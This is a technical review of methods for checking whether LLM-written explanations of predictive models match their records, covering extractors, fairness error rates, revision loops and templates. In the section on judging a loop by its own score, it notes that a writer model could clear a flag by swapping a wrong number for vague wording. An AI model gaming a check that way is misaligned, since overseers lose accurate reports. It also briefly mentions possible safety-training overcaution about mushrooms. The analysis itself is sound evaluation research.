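Early versions of the Grader regularly missed a wrong direction when the numbers in the sentence were right. They also gave failing grades to accurate narratives that left out some of the values. Zytek and colleagues added an explicit instruction for each problem and had GPT-4o reason step by step before grading. An extractor is less prone to the first problem because it has to return a sign for every feature, and code does the comparison.

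The Grader graded each narrative five times, and Zytek and colleagues set up an alert for cases where fewer than four of the five grades agreed. The alert never went off, so the grades were consistent, but GPT-4o could make the same mistake five times.

#### Larger than what?

Comparative words remained a problem. Phrases such as "the larger file size" may be why the Grader failed every narrative from one of the two PDF sets on accuracy in the best-scoring settings, since the record gave no average to compare against. The same sentence would have passed with Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' extractor, which would have taken the number and ignored the word "larger". Without an average, "larger" is a background statement that might be true or false, so the check should report it as unsupported rather than pass or fail it. Zytek and colleagues propose adding averages or distributions to the record,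 which would let code decide what counts as large.

The Grader's mistake about the mushroom narrative may have a different cause. Zytek and colleagues wonder whether GPT-4o's safety training makes it overcautious about poisonous mushrooms. A hand-written example from the same set treats broad gills and a lack of odour as signs that a mushroom is safe, but they have the opposite effect in this record, so the Grader may also have relied on what it had learned about mushrooms in training. If so, it may make the same error as the language models that write the narratives, which sometimes replace a surprising direction with the expected one. It would then be most likely to fail a correct narrative when the record is surprising, and perhaps to pass a narrative that wrongly gives the expected direction.

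An extractor could make the same mistake with an unclear sentence, but it doesn't have to judge whether a claim is right. Its output also identifies the feature and the kind of error, whereas the Grader's accuracy mark applies to the whole narrative. Extracting the claims and checking them with code seems the better default for facts in the record. A rubric is more useful for qualities such as fluency, which have no correct answer to look up.

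### What people need to check

All these reliability figures depend on people reading narratives. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that manual checks don't scale and can't run while a system is in use, so they wanted an automatic check. But an automatic check still has to be tested against a sample of human judgements. That sample should include narratives the check has passed, because people who read only the flagged ones will find its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

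Human judgements aren't perfect either. Ichmoukhamedov's team know SHAP well, but seven of the 60 narratives they wrote themselves contained mistakes or unclear sentences. Zytek and colleagues dropped a grade for narratives that were "accurate but misleading" because neither people nor language models applied it consistently. That is a pity, because a narrative can mislead without getting anything wrong, for example by describing a narrow result as a clear one. Two people could grade the same narratives independently and discuss the ones they disagree on. The disagreements would at least show which phrases to avoid.

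People are also needed to judge what can't be checked against the record. *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation of narratives into three dimensions, which He and Martens summarise as faithfulness to the explanation method, linguistic quality, and usefulness to people. Completeness and rank, sign and value accuracy belong to faithfulness. The Grader's marks for fluency and conciseness belong to linguistic quality, while usefulness has to be tested with readers.

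Judging a text on its fluency, its fidelity to the record and its usefulness doesn't fully test whether its background statements are true. A false claim about muscle elasticity, for example, can be fluent, leave every fact from the record intact, and even make an explanation feel more useful.

### A check for contrastive records

These studies all use SHAP tables. Natalie's record has only a chosen option, a contrast option and two lists of concepts, with no ranks or SHAP values. The same method should still work, but the adaptation below is untested.

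The extractor would receive the finished text, the names of all seven exercises and the names of all the concepts the scoring function uses. As before, it wouldn't receive the record. It would return the recommended exercise, the exercise it is compared with, and one entry for each claimed advantage, consisting of the concept and the exercise that comes out ahead. Code would then answer four questions:

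- Are the chosen option and the contrast option right?
- Is every concept in the record's lists of differing concepts?
- Does each advantage belong to the right option?
- Does every concept in the record appear in the text?

For Natalie, the comparison would look like this:

| Claim in the text | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends pilates | Chosen option: pilates | Match |
| Compares it with resistance training | Contrast option: resistance training | Match |
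| Resistance training may be better for muscle | Muscle favours resistance training | Match |
| Pilates is better for flexibility | Flexibility favours pilates | Match |
| Pilates tones muscles | No entry | Background, check elsewhere |

The extractor could misread the last row. "Pilates tones muscles" describes pilates but doesn't claim that pilates is better for muscle than resistance training. If the extractor recorded it as an advantage for pilates, the code would report a false contradiction. The prompt therefore has to separate comparisons from plain descriptions.

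Now suppose a worse text contained the claim that pilates is better than resistance training for flexibility and muscle, and gentler on the joints. Only two of these three concepts are in the record, so the share of permitted concepts is 2/3. Of those two, only flexibility is credited to the right exercise, so the accuracy of the advantages is 1/2. Completeness is 2/2, because the text mentions both concepts on which the exercises differ. As with invented features in a SHAP narrative, the extractor needs an "other" category for claims such as the one about joints. Otherwise it might omit the claim or label it as intensity.

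For case statements, the extractor also needs to return the goals and preferences that the text attributes to the character. Code could then compare them with the encoded description and catch mistakes such as GPT-4's mix-up of indoor and outdoor preferences.

Extraction may well be easier here than with SHAP tables. The extractor only has to decide which of two exercises a sentence favours, which most sentences should make clear, and doesn't have to work out whether "slightly" outranks "minor". But a score of 50% for the advantages would be no better than guessing.

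A builder should test the check with small errors rather than large ones before relying on it. One way is to take texts that a person has confirmed as correct and make one change to each, by swapping the two exercises in a sentence, adding a concept that isn't in the record, or deleting one that is. The share of altered texts that the check flags for each kind of change would show which errors it misses. The share of unaltered texts that it flags would be the false-alarm rate.

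## False statements that remain, and whom they affect

In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, the first author read GPT-4's explanations and found some mixed-up preferences but no other major hallucinations. The paper reports no further check of the explanations.

A careful reader will usually notice if a text recommends the wrong exercise or gives a character the wrong goal, so errors of that kind were probably rare. But the paper doesn't give the number of mix-ups or of texts she read, so the error rate can't be calculated.

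Participants had 14 tasks with AI support and seven exercises to choose from. If everyone saw the same 14 characters and GPT-4 wrote each explanation once, a full set would contain 98 texts, of which 14 would be one-sided and 84 contrastive (six per character, one for each of the other exercises). Even if all 98 were free of errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. New characters could also produce more errors if the team used the same characters to revise the prompts and to do the final review.

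The review is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 mostly followed the record in this small task, but weak evidence about rare errors and about claims that only an exercise scientist could judge.

### Error rates in five language models

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives error rates for decisions that went against someone, where a wrong explanation probably does the most harm. The researchers trained a predictive model on each of four datasets, leaving out protected attributes, and drew 100 such decisions from each.

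| People in the data | Predicted outcome | Adverse decision | Cut-off | Adverse decisions among test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants, 1970s | Bad credit risk | No loan | 25% | 134 of 200 |
| Saudi private-sector employees | Leaving the firm | No promotion | 40% | 125 of 235 |
| Portuguese secondary-school students | Failing the final year | Remedial classes | 10% | 100 of 130 |
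| Law students | Failing the bar exam | No admission to law school | 50% | 585 of 4,086 |

The last three decisions are hypothetical. The researchers chose the cut-offs to get enough adverse decisions, and the cut-off for students is so low that more than three-quarters of the test students would have to take remedial classes.

Five language models then wrote each person a message of at most 250 words explaining the decision and suggesting what to do next. The prompt contained the person's profile, typical values among people with a favourable decision, the predicted probability, the cut-off and the three features with the largest SHAP values. It also stated that the predictive model had not used the protected attributes.

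The researchers varied what the profile revealed about those attributes, which included sex, age, health and race. One version of the prompt gave the true values and another left them out. A third changed only one attribute, for example by labelling a woman as a man, so any systematic change in the text must come from the label.

The next table covers the 400 narratives that each language model wrote when the prompt included the true attributes. An extractor and code produced the scores, as described in the previous section.

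| Language model | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right | All three signs right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 72% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 36% |

The last column is the sign accuracy cubed, because each narrative should cover three features. Cubing assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't, since one unusual profile can lead to several errors in the same text. For GPT-4o mini, the true share of narratives with three correct signs could be anywhere from 14%, if no narrative had more than one error, to 71%, if every narrative with an error had all three signs wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range is only 96% to 99%, so the assumption hardly matters.

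Ranks are harder even for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each of its rank errors is a swap of two features, about one narrative in nine contains a swap.

People who know SHAP well don't do much better. The team members who wrote narratives for Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues got about 97% of signs and 94% to 97% of ranks right. The comparison is rough because those cases were different and weren't all adverse decisions.

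In the fairness study, more expensive models were generally more accurate, and the researchers worry that institutions with less money will give people less accurate explanations. But at the prices they list, Claude Sonnet 4.6's output for a 250-word text costs about a quarter of a cent, and the prompt probably adds less than a cent, so few lenders would choose a worse model to save that amount. Privacy is a stronger reason to use a small model, because an institution can run one on its own machines without sending applicants' data to another company.

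### Plausible falsehoods

The researchers call the most frequent kind of error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the record. Usually the narrative presents a feature that helped the person as a reason for the decision against them, which accounts for 86% of all wrong signs. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, described 51% to 59% of helpful features as harmful, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their average sign accuracy understates the problem, because a language model that called every feature harmful would still be right about all the harmful ones.

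The German loan data contain three values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". They account for 43% of the wrong signs in the loan narratives. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. Even these two models therefore have much higher error rates on such values than their overall averages.

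#### When prior belief overrides the record

In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted chance of leaving in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Language models made the same kind of error in the experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, where they changed reversed signs back to the expected ones. The tables in that experiment were deliberately absurd, but the Saudi tables were genuine, so a builder can't assume that a correct record will prevent the error.

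A language model's prior beliefs can also affect how it ranks features. In the loan narratives, GPT-4o mini named the checking account as the most important feature whatever its actual rank.

#### When nothing in the record supports the decision

In a third of the student cases, all three features in the record lowered the predicted risk of failing. The prompt still called for an explanation of why the student had to take remedial classes, and Ministral 14B and Mistral Large responded by describing favourable features as risks. They wrote sentences such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

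Suppose a student has a predicted risk of 15%, which is above the 10% cut-off even though the three main features all lowered the risk. The prompt included both numbers, so the narrative could have truthfully stated that none of the main factors counted against the student and that the cut-off was very low. Other features may have raised the risk, but the language model didn't receive their SHAP values.

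Code can detect such cases before the language model starts writing, just as it can detect an empty list in a contrastive record. The language model can then be prompted to explain the cut-off or the smaller features instead.

GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts of the case. In the Saudi narratives, it replaced an employee's value with the most common value among employees who had received a favourable decision, then made up an explanation to fit. For example, it told employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. The wrong facts seem to have come from the typical values in the prompt.

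### How the same mistake affects groups differently

GPT-4o mini made its mistake about work experience regardless of who the employee was. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, the share with the right sign for the most important feature fell only from 34% to 32%. The mistake still affected women and young people more, because more of them have one to five years of experience.

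| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have one to five years of experience | 53% | 26% |
| Expected share with a wrong sign from this mistake alone | 50% | 25% |
| Measured share with a wrong sign for the most important feature | 63% | 30% |

The middle row multiplies the first row by 37/39 and assumes that experience was the most important feature for all these employees. On that assumption, this single mistake explains about 25 points of the 33-percentage-point gap between women and men. For employees aged 21 to 30, the same calculation gives 65% with a wrong sign, compared with a measured 66%.

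Hiding sex and age from the language model can't fix this mistake, because it doesn't depend on the model having that information. Nor can it fix GPT-4o mini's tendency to rank the checking account first. The account was the most important feature for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the narratives named the right top feature more often for men (90%) than for women (65%).

Students in poor health were more likely than others to have a record containing nothing that supported the decision (44% versus 25%). When the prompt left out health, Ministral 14B got 56% of the signs right for these students and 75% for healthier ones. For Mistral Large, the figures were 83% and 92%.

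GPT-4o mini invented values more often when the attributes were hidden, in 20 of the 38 Saudi cases rather than 6. Value accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21 to 30. The researchers don't explain why. A similar drop among employees without health problems suggests that the effect isn't specific to women or young people. The study used only one prompt template and one text per case and condition. Because small changes to a prompt can alter a language model's output unexpectedly, another prompt might not show the same effect.

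The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy, none of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. They couldn't identify the cause of six. They ran hundreds of small batches of tests and corrected for multiple comparisons only within each batch, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The findings about experience and checking accounts are more convincing, because one can trace them to a particular mistake in the texts.

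### What changes when the prompt reveals protected attributes

Better language models still produce some differences between groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 17 of the 34 significant differences in which features a narrative mentions. Most of these 17 arise because, when the law-school prompt revealed an applicant's race and gender, the model sometimes added a disclaimer that they had played no role in the decision. The disclaimer appeared in 38% of the narratives for non-white applicants (60% for Hispanic applicants) and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share with the disclaimer fell from 38% to 10%.

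The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space. Claude Sonnet 4.6's law narratives mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three when they included a disclaimer and 23.6% when they didn't. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 28.0% of these features when the prompt hid race and gender and 14.7% when it revealed them.

The law data have just three features outside the top three, so the drop from 28.0% to 14.7% means each narrative mentions only about 0.4 fewer features on average. The disclaimers don't seem to explain the whole drop. Revealing race and gender added a disclaimer to about 30% of the narratives for non-white applicants. If each disclaimer lowered its narrative's percentage by 13 points, together they would account for only about 4 points of the 13-point average drop.

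GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for students in poor health and in 2% of those for healthier students. Nearly half of these mentions included the claim that health affects results, although the prompt stated that the predictive model hadn't used health. Labelling healthy students as unhealthy raised the share of their narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. The numbers are small (28% is 12 students), but a student who reads that poor health can affect school performance will probably conclude that it counted against them.

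The researchers also measured tone, using a list of positive and negative words:

S = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

Scores range from −1, when every listed word in the text is negative, to 1, when every one is positive. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers labelled the girls as boys, the girls' average fell to 0.36, so the label seems to have caused the difference. GPT-4o mini's tone also became slightly more negative when they labelled older loan applicants as 25 years old.

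If a narrative contains 20 listed words, a difference of 0.07 amounts to less than one word changing from positive to negative. The list comes from research on product reviews, and it counts "risk" as negative even where it is part of the predicted outcome. Readers may not notice differences this small, and the study didn't ask any readers.

Differences in content aren't always unfair. The law narratives mentioned an applicant's undergraduate grade average more often when it was above that of accepted applicants, which was more often true of women. When the researchers labelled men as women, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the grade in 13% of their narratives, compared with 54% for actual women. The grades therefore explain the difference better than the label does, and mentioning a person's good grades seems reasonable.

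Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant difference between groups when the prompt hid the protected attributes. This is the best combination in the study, but it doesn't prove equal treatment, because with 50 people in each group, even five errors in one and none in the other would fall just short of significance.

### Newer language models

The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to check their paper's grammar and numbers, but the best model they tested as a writer was the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error rates they report may therefore be too high for the newest models.

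Musicco and colleagues tested two other recent models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, on predictions of diabetes and stroke. With a single prompt, 99% to 100% of the signs in the models' texts matched the record. Institutions can run both models on their own hardware, so they may no longer have to accept the error rates of Ministral 14B to preserve privacy.

But this test was probably easier. The fairness study included only adverse decisions, and many of its errors came from records in which a feature's effect had a surprising direction or nothing supported the decision. Musicco and colleagues don't report separate results for cases like these. Their record also included an interpretation of each feature, so the language model had less to infer. A fair comparison would require running the newer models on the fairness study's 400 adverse decisions.

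The complete XstrAI system did much worse on texts for patients than simple prompts did in the same study. Only 70% of the signs matched in its patient texts, compared with 100% in its texts for clinicians and data scientists. One reason may be that some errors got past the reviewer. In one draft that the reviewer did catch, all the main features were listed under the heading "Why the model said that", although hypertension and gender had lowered the predicted risk of stroke. The extractor may also have guessed wrong where a simplified text left the direction unclear. Simple language alone doesn't explain the problem, since the same language models scored 99% when a single prompt asked them to write for patients.

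### Causes of a prediction and causes in the world

Even if every sign is right, a narrative can still turn a fact about the prediction into a claim about the world. Three similar-sounding sentences need different evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The 48-month term raised your predicted risk | The SHAP value |
| With an 18-month term, your predicted risk would have been lower | A second run of the predictive model |
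| Long loans make people more likely to default | Research on borrowers that separates cause from correlation |

A narrative that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a loan applicant shows how easily a text can move between them. The narrative got full marks for values, signs and ranks, but it stated that longer loans "significantly increase the perceived risk of default" and that a low account balance had raised concerns about the applicant's ability to repay. The predictive model is a collection of decision trees, so it cannot have concerns. The word "perceived" qualifies the first claim a little, but many readers will still take it as a fact about loans.

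The narrative then described a shorter loan, ideally of about 18 months, as the "most impactful step" towards approval. The record doesn't support this because it contains no prediction for a different term. The prompt required next steps, so the language model had to supply some. The narrative also included advice to borrow less. The loan amount wasn't among the top three features, so the language model had no information on whether it had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The automatic check compares only the stated amount with the record, so it can't flag this advice.

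Some of the plausible falsehoods may also occur because the language model treats every feature as a cause. Having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these applicants kept their money at another bank. Closing an account is not a plausible way to make people repay their loans, so a language model that treats the feature as a cause may reverse its direction. One could test this by adding a note to the record that a feature may predict an outcome without causing it, and checking whether the language model then reverses fewer signs.

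XstrAI's review step checks for causal claims, which its record forbids, but Musicco and colleagues don't report how often drafts failed this check or how many final texts still contained them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* doesn't count causal claims either.

An extractor could provide a first estimate by assigning each claim about a feature to one of the three rows in the table, with people checking a sample. Searching for words such as "causes" or "leads to" would miss causal suggestions made in other ways, such as through the order of features. In XstrAI's texts for patients, features that a patient can change moved up the order by an average of 0.6 places, while the others moved down by 0.3. Putting body mass index before age can suggest that losing weight would lower the predicted risk, even without an explicit claim.

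### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include credit scoring, education and employment. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out that Article 86 doesn't address differences between the explanations that different groups receive. The Act takes effect in stages, so a builder needs to check when Article 86 applies to their system. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell them that they can request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used. If a narrative lists a credit history that helped the applicant as a reason for rejection,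 a lender that uses it as the official notice could be breaking the rule.

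## Enforcing the record with revision loops, placeholders and templates

Instructions don't prevent every error, and even one wrong reason in a loan rejection matters. A developer can add a loop that finds errors and sends the text back for rewriting, or have code write the parts that must be correct, so the language model has fewer chances to make mistakes.

### One round of revision

He and Martens built a loop from up to four agents, each a language model or a piece of code with a single task:

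- The writer produces the narrative and rewrites it when it receives feedback.
- The evaluator is an extractor plus the code that compares its output with the record. It names each feature that has an error, and whether the error is in the rank, sign or value.
- The critic looks up the right answers in the record and turns the error report into instructions. In one version the critic is only code, and in the other a language model also condenses the instructions.
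- The coherence agent reads the narrative without the record and suggests ways to make it flow better.

The student narrative with three mistakes shows how a round works. The evaluator reports that the narrative gives going out the wrong rank and value, past failures the wrong rank, and weekend drinking the wrong sign. The report doesn't include the right answers, so the critic adds them: going out has a value of 4, weekend drinking lowered the predicted chance of passing, and the two features with the wrong ranks should swap places. The writer then receives its original prompt (which includes the SHAP table), its last narrative and the feedback, with an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. The new version goes back to the evaluator.

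The loop stops when the evaluator finds no errors or after a maximum number of rounds. In He and Martens's system, the maximum is three rounds, counting the original narrative, so each text gets at most two rewrites. When the coherence agent takes part, the loop always runs all its rounds, even if the narrative already matches the record.

### Five designs and five language models

He and Martens tested five combinations of these agents on 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets (students, football, credit, diabetes and stroke). They chose the worst of four sets written by an older DeepSeek model, to leave more room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as evaluator, initially flagged 30 of the 100.

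The next table shows how many narratives still had a flag after two rewrites. In each column, a single language model filled every role that needed one.

| Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and evaluator (basic design) | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| With critic (language model) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With critic (code only) | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
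| With critic (language model) and coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| With critic (code only) and coherence agent | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

Claude with the basic design gave the best result. Flagged narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one round of rewriting and to 3 after a second, a 90% reduction. This took only 36 rewrites because most narratives passed the first check.

The other three language models needed the critic. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp failed to fix 14 narratives with the basic design, and He and Martens attribute 10 of those failures to feedback that named the error but didn't give the right answer. Claude and GPT-5 seem to have found the answer in the SHAP table, though Claude also failed to correct one applicant's savings when the feedback didn't include the right value. Across all five language models, the code-only critic left 42 flags in 500 narratives, compared with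 67 for the basic design. The code-only critic also needs no extra call to a language model, so it looks like the best default.

The critic's feedback can also prevent a correction. For the narrative that introduced its last and least important feature with "most critically", the critic's feedback was to put the features in the order they were already in and change nothing else. The writer left the text unchanged, including the error. Feedback that gave the true ranks and asked for wording to match them would have been better.

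The loop seems to help with surprising records, which caused many of the plausible falsehoods in the fairness study. In one record, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the original narrative described it as a disadvantage. Claude's loops fixed errors of this kind, according to He and Martens. DeepSeek's loops left one such error, in the same student's narrative, whether or not they included the critic.

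When He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites with the code-only critic, four of the five language models stopped improving after about two rounds, while Llama needed about six. A better first draft can help more than extra rounds. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised the older model's narratives, 7 flags remained. When it wrote its own first drafts, every final narrative matched the record, and the one remaining flag was a false alarm.

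Longer records make the task harder. With eight features instead of four, rank accuracy after two rewrites was 97% for DeepSeek, 83% for GPT-5, and about 80% for Mistral and Llama.

#### Why coherence feedback made things worse

With the coherence agent, many narratives ended up with wrong feature ranks. For Claude with the language-model critic, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86%. In one loan narrative, the agent suggested placing a sentence about other instalment plans, which had counted against the applicant, after all the favourable factors. The text would read more smoothly, but the features would no longer be in order of importance.

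The comparison is somewhat unfair to the coherence agent. Because these designs never stop early, about 70 narratives that had passed the first check went through two rewrites they didn't need, and each rewrite can introduce new errors. A builder who wants smoother text could run the coherence agent first and the evaluator last. Stating ranks in words would also help, so that moving a sentence doesn't change what it implies about importance.

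### Judging a loop by its own score

The same evaluator guides the revision loop and produces the figures in the table, so it is hard to tell whether the texts improved or only became more likely to pass its check.

With majority voting among five extractors, the number of flagged narratives over all five designs fell from 73 to 56 for Claude, from 74 to 50 for GPT-5, from 122 to 97 for Mistral and from 111 to 83 for Llama. It rose from 71 to 86 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was already the best extractor. But voting changed the measurement as well as the feedback, so some of the improvement may reflect fewer false alarms rather than better text.

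The writer can also adapt to the extractor. With the basic design, Claude changed a football narrative to call possession "the second most impactful factor", which made the ranks easier to extract and also helped human readers. But a writer could clear a flag by replacing a wrong number with a word such as "often", because the scoring formula counts an unstated value as correct.

Stopping as soon as a narrative passes a check also gives the extractor several chances to miss the same error. If the writer can't fix an error and the extractor misses it 5% of the time, the chance that it gets through at least one of three checks is about 14%, assuming the misses are independent. He and Martens left misses out of their analysis, so it is unclear how often this happened. It may be more likely when the same language model writes and checks, because whatever made the error plausible in writing can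 also make it plausible in checking.

A fairer test would score the final texts with an extractor from a different developer that took no part in the loop.

#### Background statements go unchecked

The extractor also lists the assumption behind each feature, but the code ignores it, so a false claim about education or medicine can't trigger a rewrite.

Corrections can produce new claims of this kind. Once the writer has to report that a lack of family support raised the prediction, it might add that students without it become more independent, because the prompt still requires a reason. The loop would then have replaced a false statement about the model, which code can detect, with a background statement that nobody checks.

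In a similar case, a student had no absences, which lowered the predicted chance of passing. The draft said that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The coherence agent proposed a firmer version: "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The record can't support this claim because the predictive model has no data on unmeasured factors. The evaluator wouldn't flag it because the rank, sign and value are still correct.

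The loop already collects the assumptions, so it would be easy to compare them with a list of approved statements and treat any that don't match as errors.

### Other multi-agent systems

XstrAI, the August 2026 system by Musicco and colleagues, has separate agents for patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each audience, one agent plans the order, tone and cautions, another writes the text, and a reviewer checks five things:

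- whether the text's claims come from the card that holds the record
- whether it preserves the direction and relative size of each effect
- whether it describes the model's behaviour, without presenting it as a diagnosis or a cause
- whether it avoids advice on treatment, prognosis and lifestyle
- whether its style suits the reader

The reviewer can send the text back to the planner, the writer or both, up to twice. These checks cover more than He and Martens's evaluator does, but a language model makes every judgement, and no code compares the claims with the card. Musicco and colleagues use Qwen to write and Gemma to review, so the reviewer doesn't grade text written by a model from its own family.

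One of their comparisons tested a simpler review loop. A single prompt to Qwen, written for no particular audience, already produced texts in which all the extracted values, signs and ranks matched the record. Adding a reviewer and rewrites couldn't improve on that, and it raised the share of repeated three-word sequences from 24% to 36%. On records that a language model already handles well, a loop adds computation and may make the style worse.

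Three language models, acting as judges, ranked XstrAI's patient texts first among those of 14 systems, although the texts' sign accuracy was 70%. Qwen's patient texts, written from a single prompt, came second with a sign accuracy of 99%. Even allowing for extraction mistakes, the judges' preferences clearly don't measure accuracy, so relying on them is risky.

*MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, none of which checks the finished text. The first makes sure that the user has supplied every feature value and the predicted class. The second confirms that the classifier predicts that class, then fits a small decision tree that imitates the classifier for similar cases. The third turns the tree's rules into a detailed explanation, and the fourth simplifies it and answers follow-up questions.

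Serafim and colleagues had 25 people rate a detailed and a simplified explanation from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Detailed | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Free of jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Simple | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Complete | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Concise | 3.0 | 3.9 |

People found the simplified text easier but slightly less complete. The ratings don't show whether it was still true. Serafim and colleagues prefer words such as "high" to phrases such as "greater than 0.5". This could introduce errors, because 0.51 is above the tree's threshold but may not be high in any ordinary sense.

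*PONTE* (2026) combines checks against the record with a structured profile of the reader's preferences, such as how technical the text should be. The system uses the profile both to write the text and to check its style. The coherence agent's results suggest that such a system should check the facts again after any change of style.

### Letting code insert the values

Placeholders can prevent some errors that a revision loop only makes rarer. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write a field's name wherever it would otherwise write a value. Code then replaces each name with the value from the data. Because the language model never writes the number itself, it can't miscopy a 4 as a 5.

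The next table shows the football team's attempts on goal in several forms. All but the last produce the same sentence.

| Form | What the language model writes for this case |
|---|---|
| Free prose | The team's 8 attempts, below the average of 12.3, lowered its predicted chances by about 5 points. |
| Placeholders for numbers | The team's {value} attempts, below the average of {average}, lowered its predicted chances by about {effect} points. |
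| Placeholders for numbers and key words | The team's {value} attempts, {above/below} the average of {average}, {raised/lowered} its predicted chances by about {effect} points. |
| Schema | Feature: attempts. Comparison: below average. Direction: lowered. (Code builds the sentence.) |
| Approved template | Nothing. Code fills in "Attempts: {value} (average {average}). Effect: {raised/lowered} the prediction by {effect} points." |

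Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested placeholders on summaries of 20 basketball games, each with a long table of statistics. Three of the researchers judged whether each placeholder named the right field for its sentence, and between 99.5% and 99.8% did. At 99.5%, if errors were independent, about 6% of narratives with 12 placeholders would have at least one wrong field. The rate is probably lower for a record with four features, which has far fewer fields to confuse.

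Some placeholders referred to fields that didn't exist. Depending on the data and the prompt, up to 4% of texts had at least one such placeholder, and in one setting 2% failed to render. These failures are less worrying than a plausible falsehood because code detects them immediately and can trigger another draft.

The effect of placeholders on quality depended on the task. With GPT-4, short biographies of fictional people written with placeholders were usually about as close to the dataset's reference texts as those written in ordinary prose, or closer, but the basketball summaries were somewhat worse. To limit the loss of quality, the language model can write ordinary prose first and then replace the values with placeholders, which takes about twice as many tokens.

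Placeholders also let a reader see where each number came from. In a study with 60 participants, hovering over a number showed its source in the table. People checked the summaries 20% faster and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but were no better at spotting errors. The researchers had created those errors by swapping one placeholder for another with a similar value, so people still missed wrong fields when they could see the source.

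#### Directions and ranks

Language models already copy numbers well, so placeholders for numbers alone prevent one of the less common errors in these narratives. Models get directions and ranks wrong more often. The placeholders in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' paper can contain calculations, such as adding the scores from two quarters to get a half-time score, so code should also be able to choose between "raised" and "lowered" from the sign of a SHAP value, or insert "the second most important factor" from the order of the table. They didn't test this on SHAP tables, but it follows directly from their method.

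Two simple checks would make placeholders stricter. Code could reject any draft in which the language model typed a digit itself, and it could require each draft to contain the placeholder for every feature in the record. The second check would measure completeness without an extractor.

The words around a placeholder can still be wrong. For example, the language model could write that, with only {value} attempts, the team showed no ambition and deserved to miss the award. The number would be right, but nothing in the record would support the rest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

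### Limiting the output to a schema

A schema describes the fields an answer must contain and the values each field may have. Many language-model services can enforce a schema during generation by blocking any token that would break it. For Natalie's explanation, the schema could allow only "muscle" and "flexibility" as concepts, and only "pilates" and "resistance training" as the exercise that does better on each. The model then couldn't add an advantage for joints.

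Even with the schema, the language model could enter the wrong value, such as pilates as the better exercise for muscle. But code can compare that entry directly with the record, without an extractor that might misread it. Since the code already has the right answer, it could also fill in the field itself and leave only the wording to the language model.

Any field that allows free text lets the language model make unsupported claims again, such as the one about toning muscles in GPT-4's entry for flexibility. A builder could keep one free-text field for background statements and check them against an approved list. If the schema has no free text, the model only chooses values that code could have looked up, and a template would do the same job.

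### Templates that a person approves once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that carefully written templates can guarantee text without hallucinations, but take a lot of work and fit only one domain. Language models have reduced that work, because a model can draft sentences with placeholders in an afternoon. A person can then correct and approve the sentences, and code can fill them in for every case without using the model again.

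The football table needs few template sentences. Each feature can be above or below average and can raise or lower the prediction, which gives four sentences per feature and 16 for four features. A few more would cover a value equal to the average, a missing value and a negligible effect. Several approved wordings for each sentence would make the text less monotonous, but there would be more to review.

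An approved sentence can also include background, such as a short explanation of why high cholesterol matters. The person who approves it should read it with both a positive and a negative SHAP value, because an explanation that fits one direction will sound absurd with the other. For a surprising direction, the template can describe the effect as unusual and give no reason.

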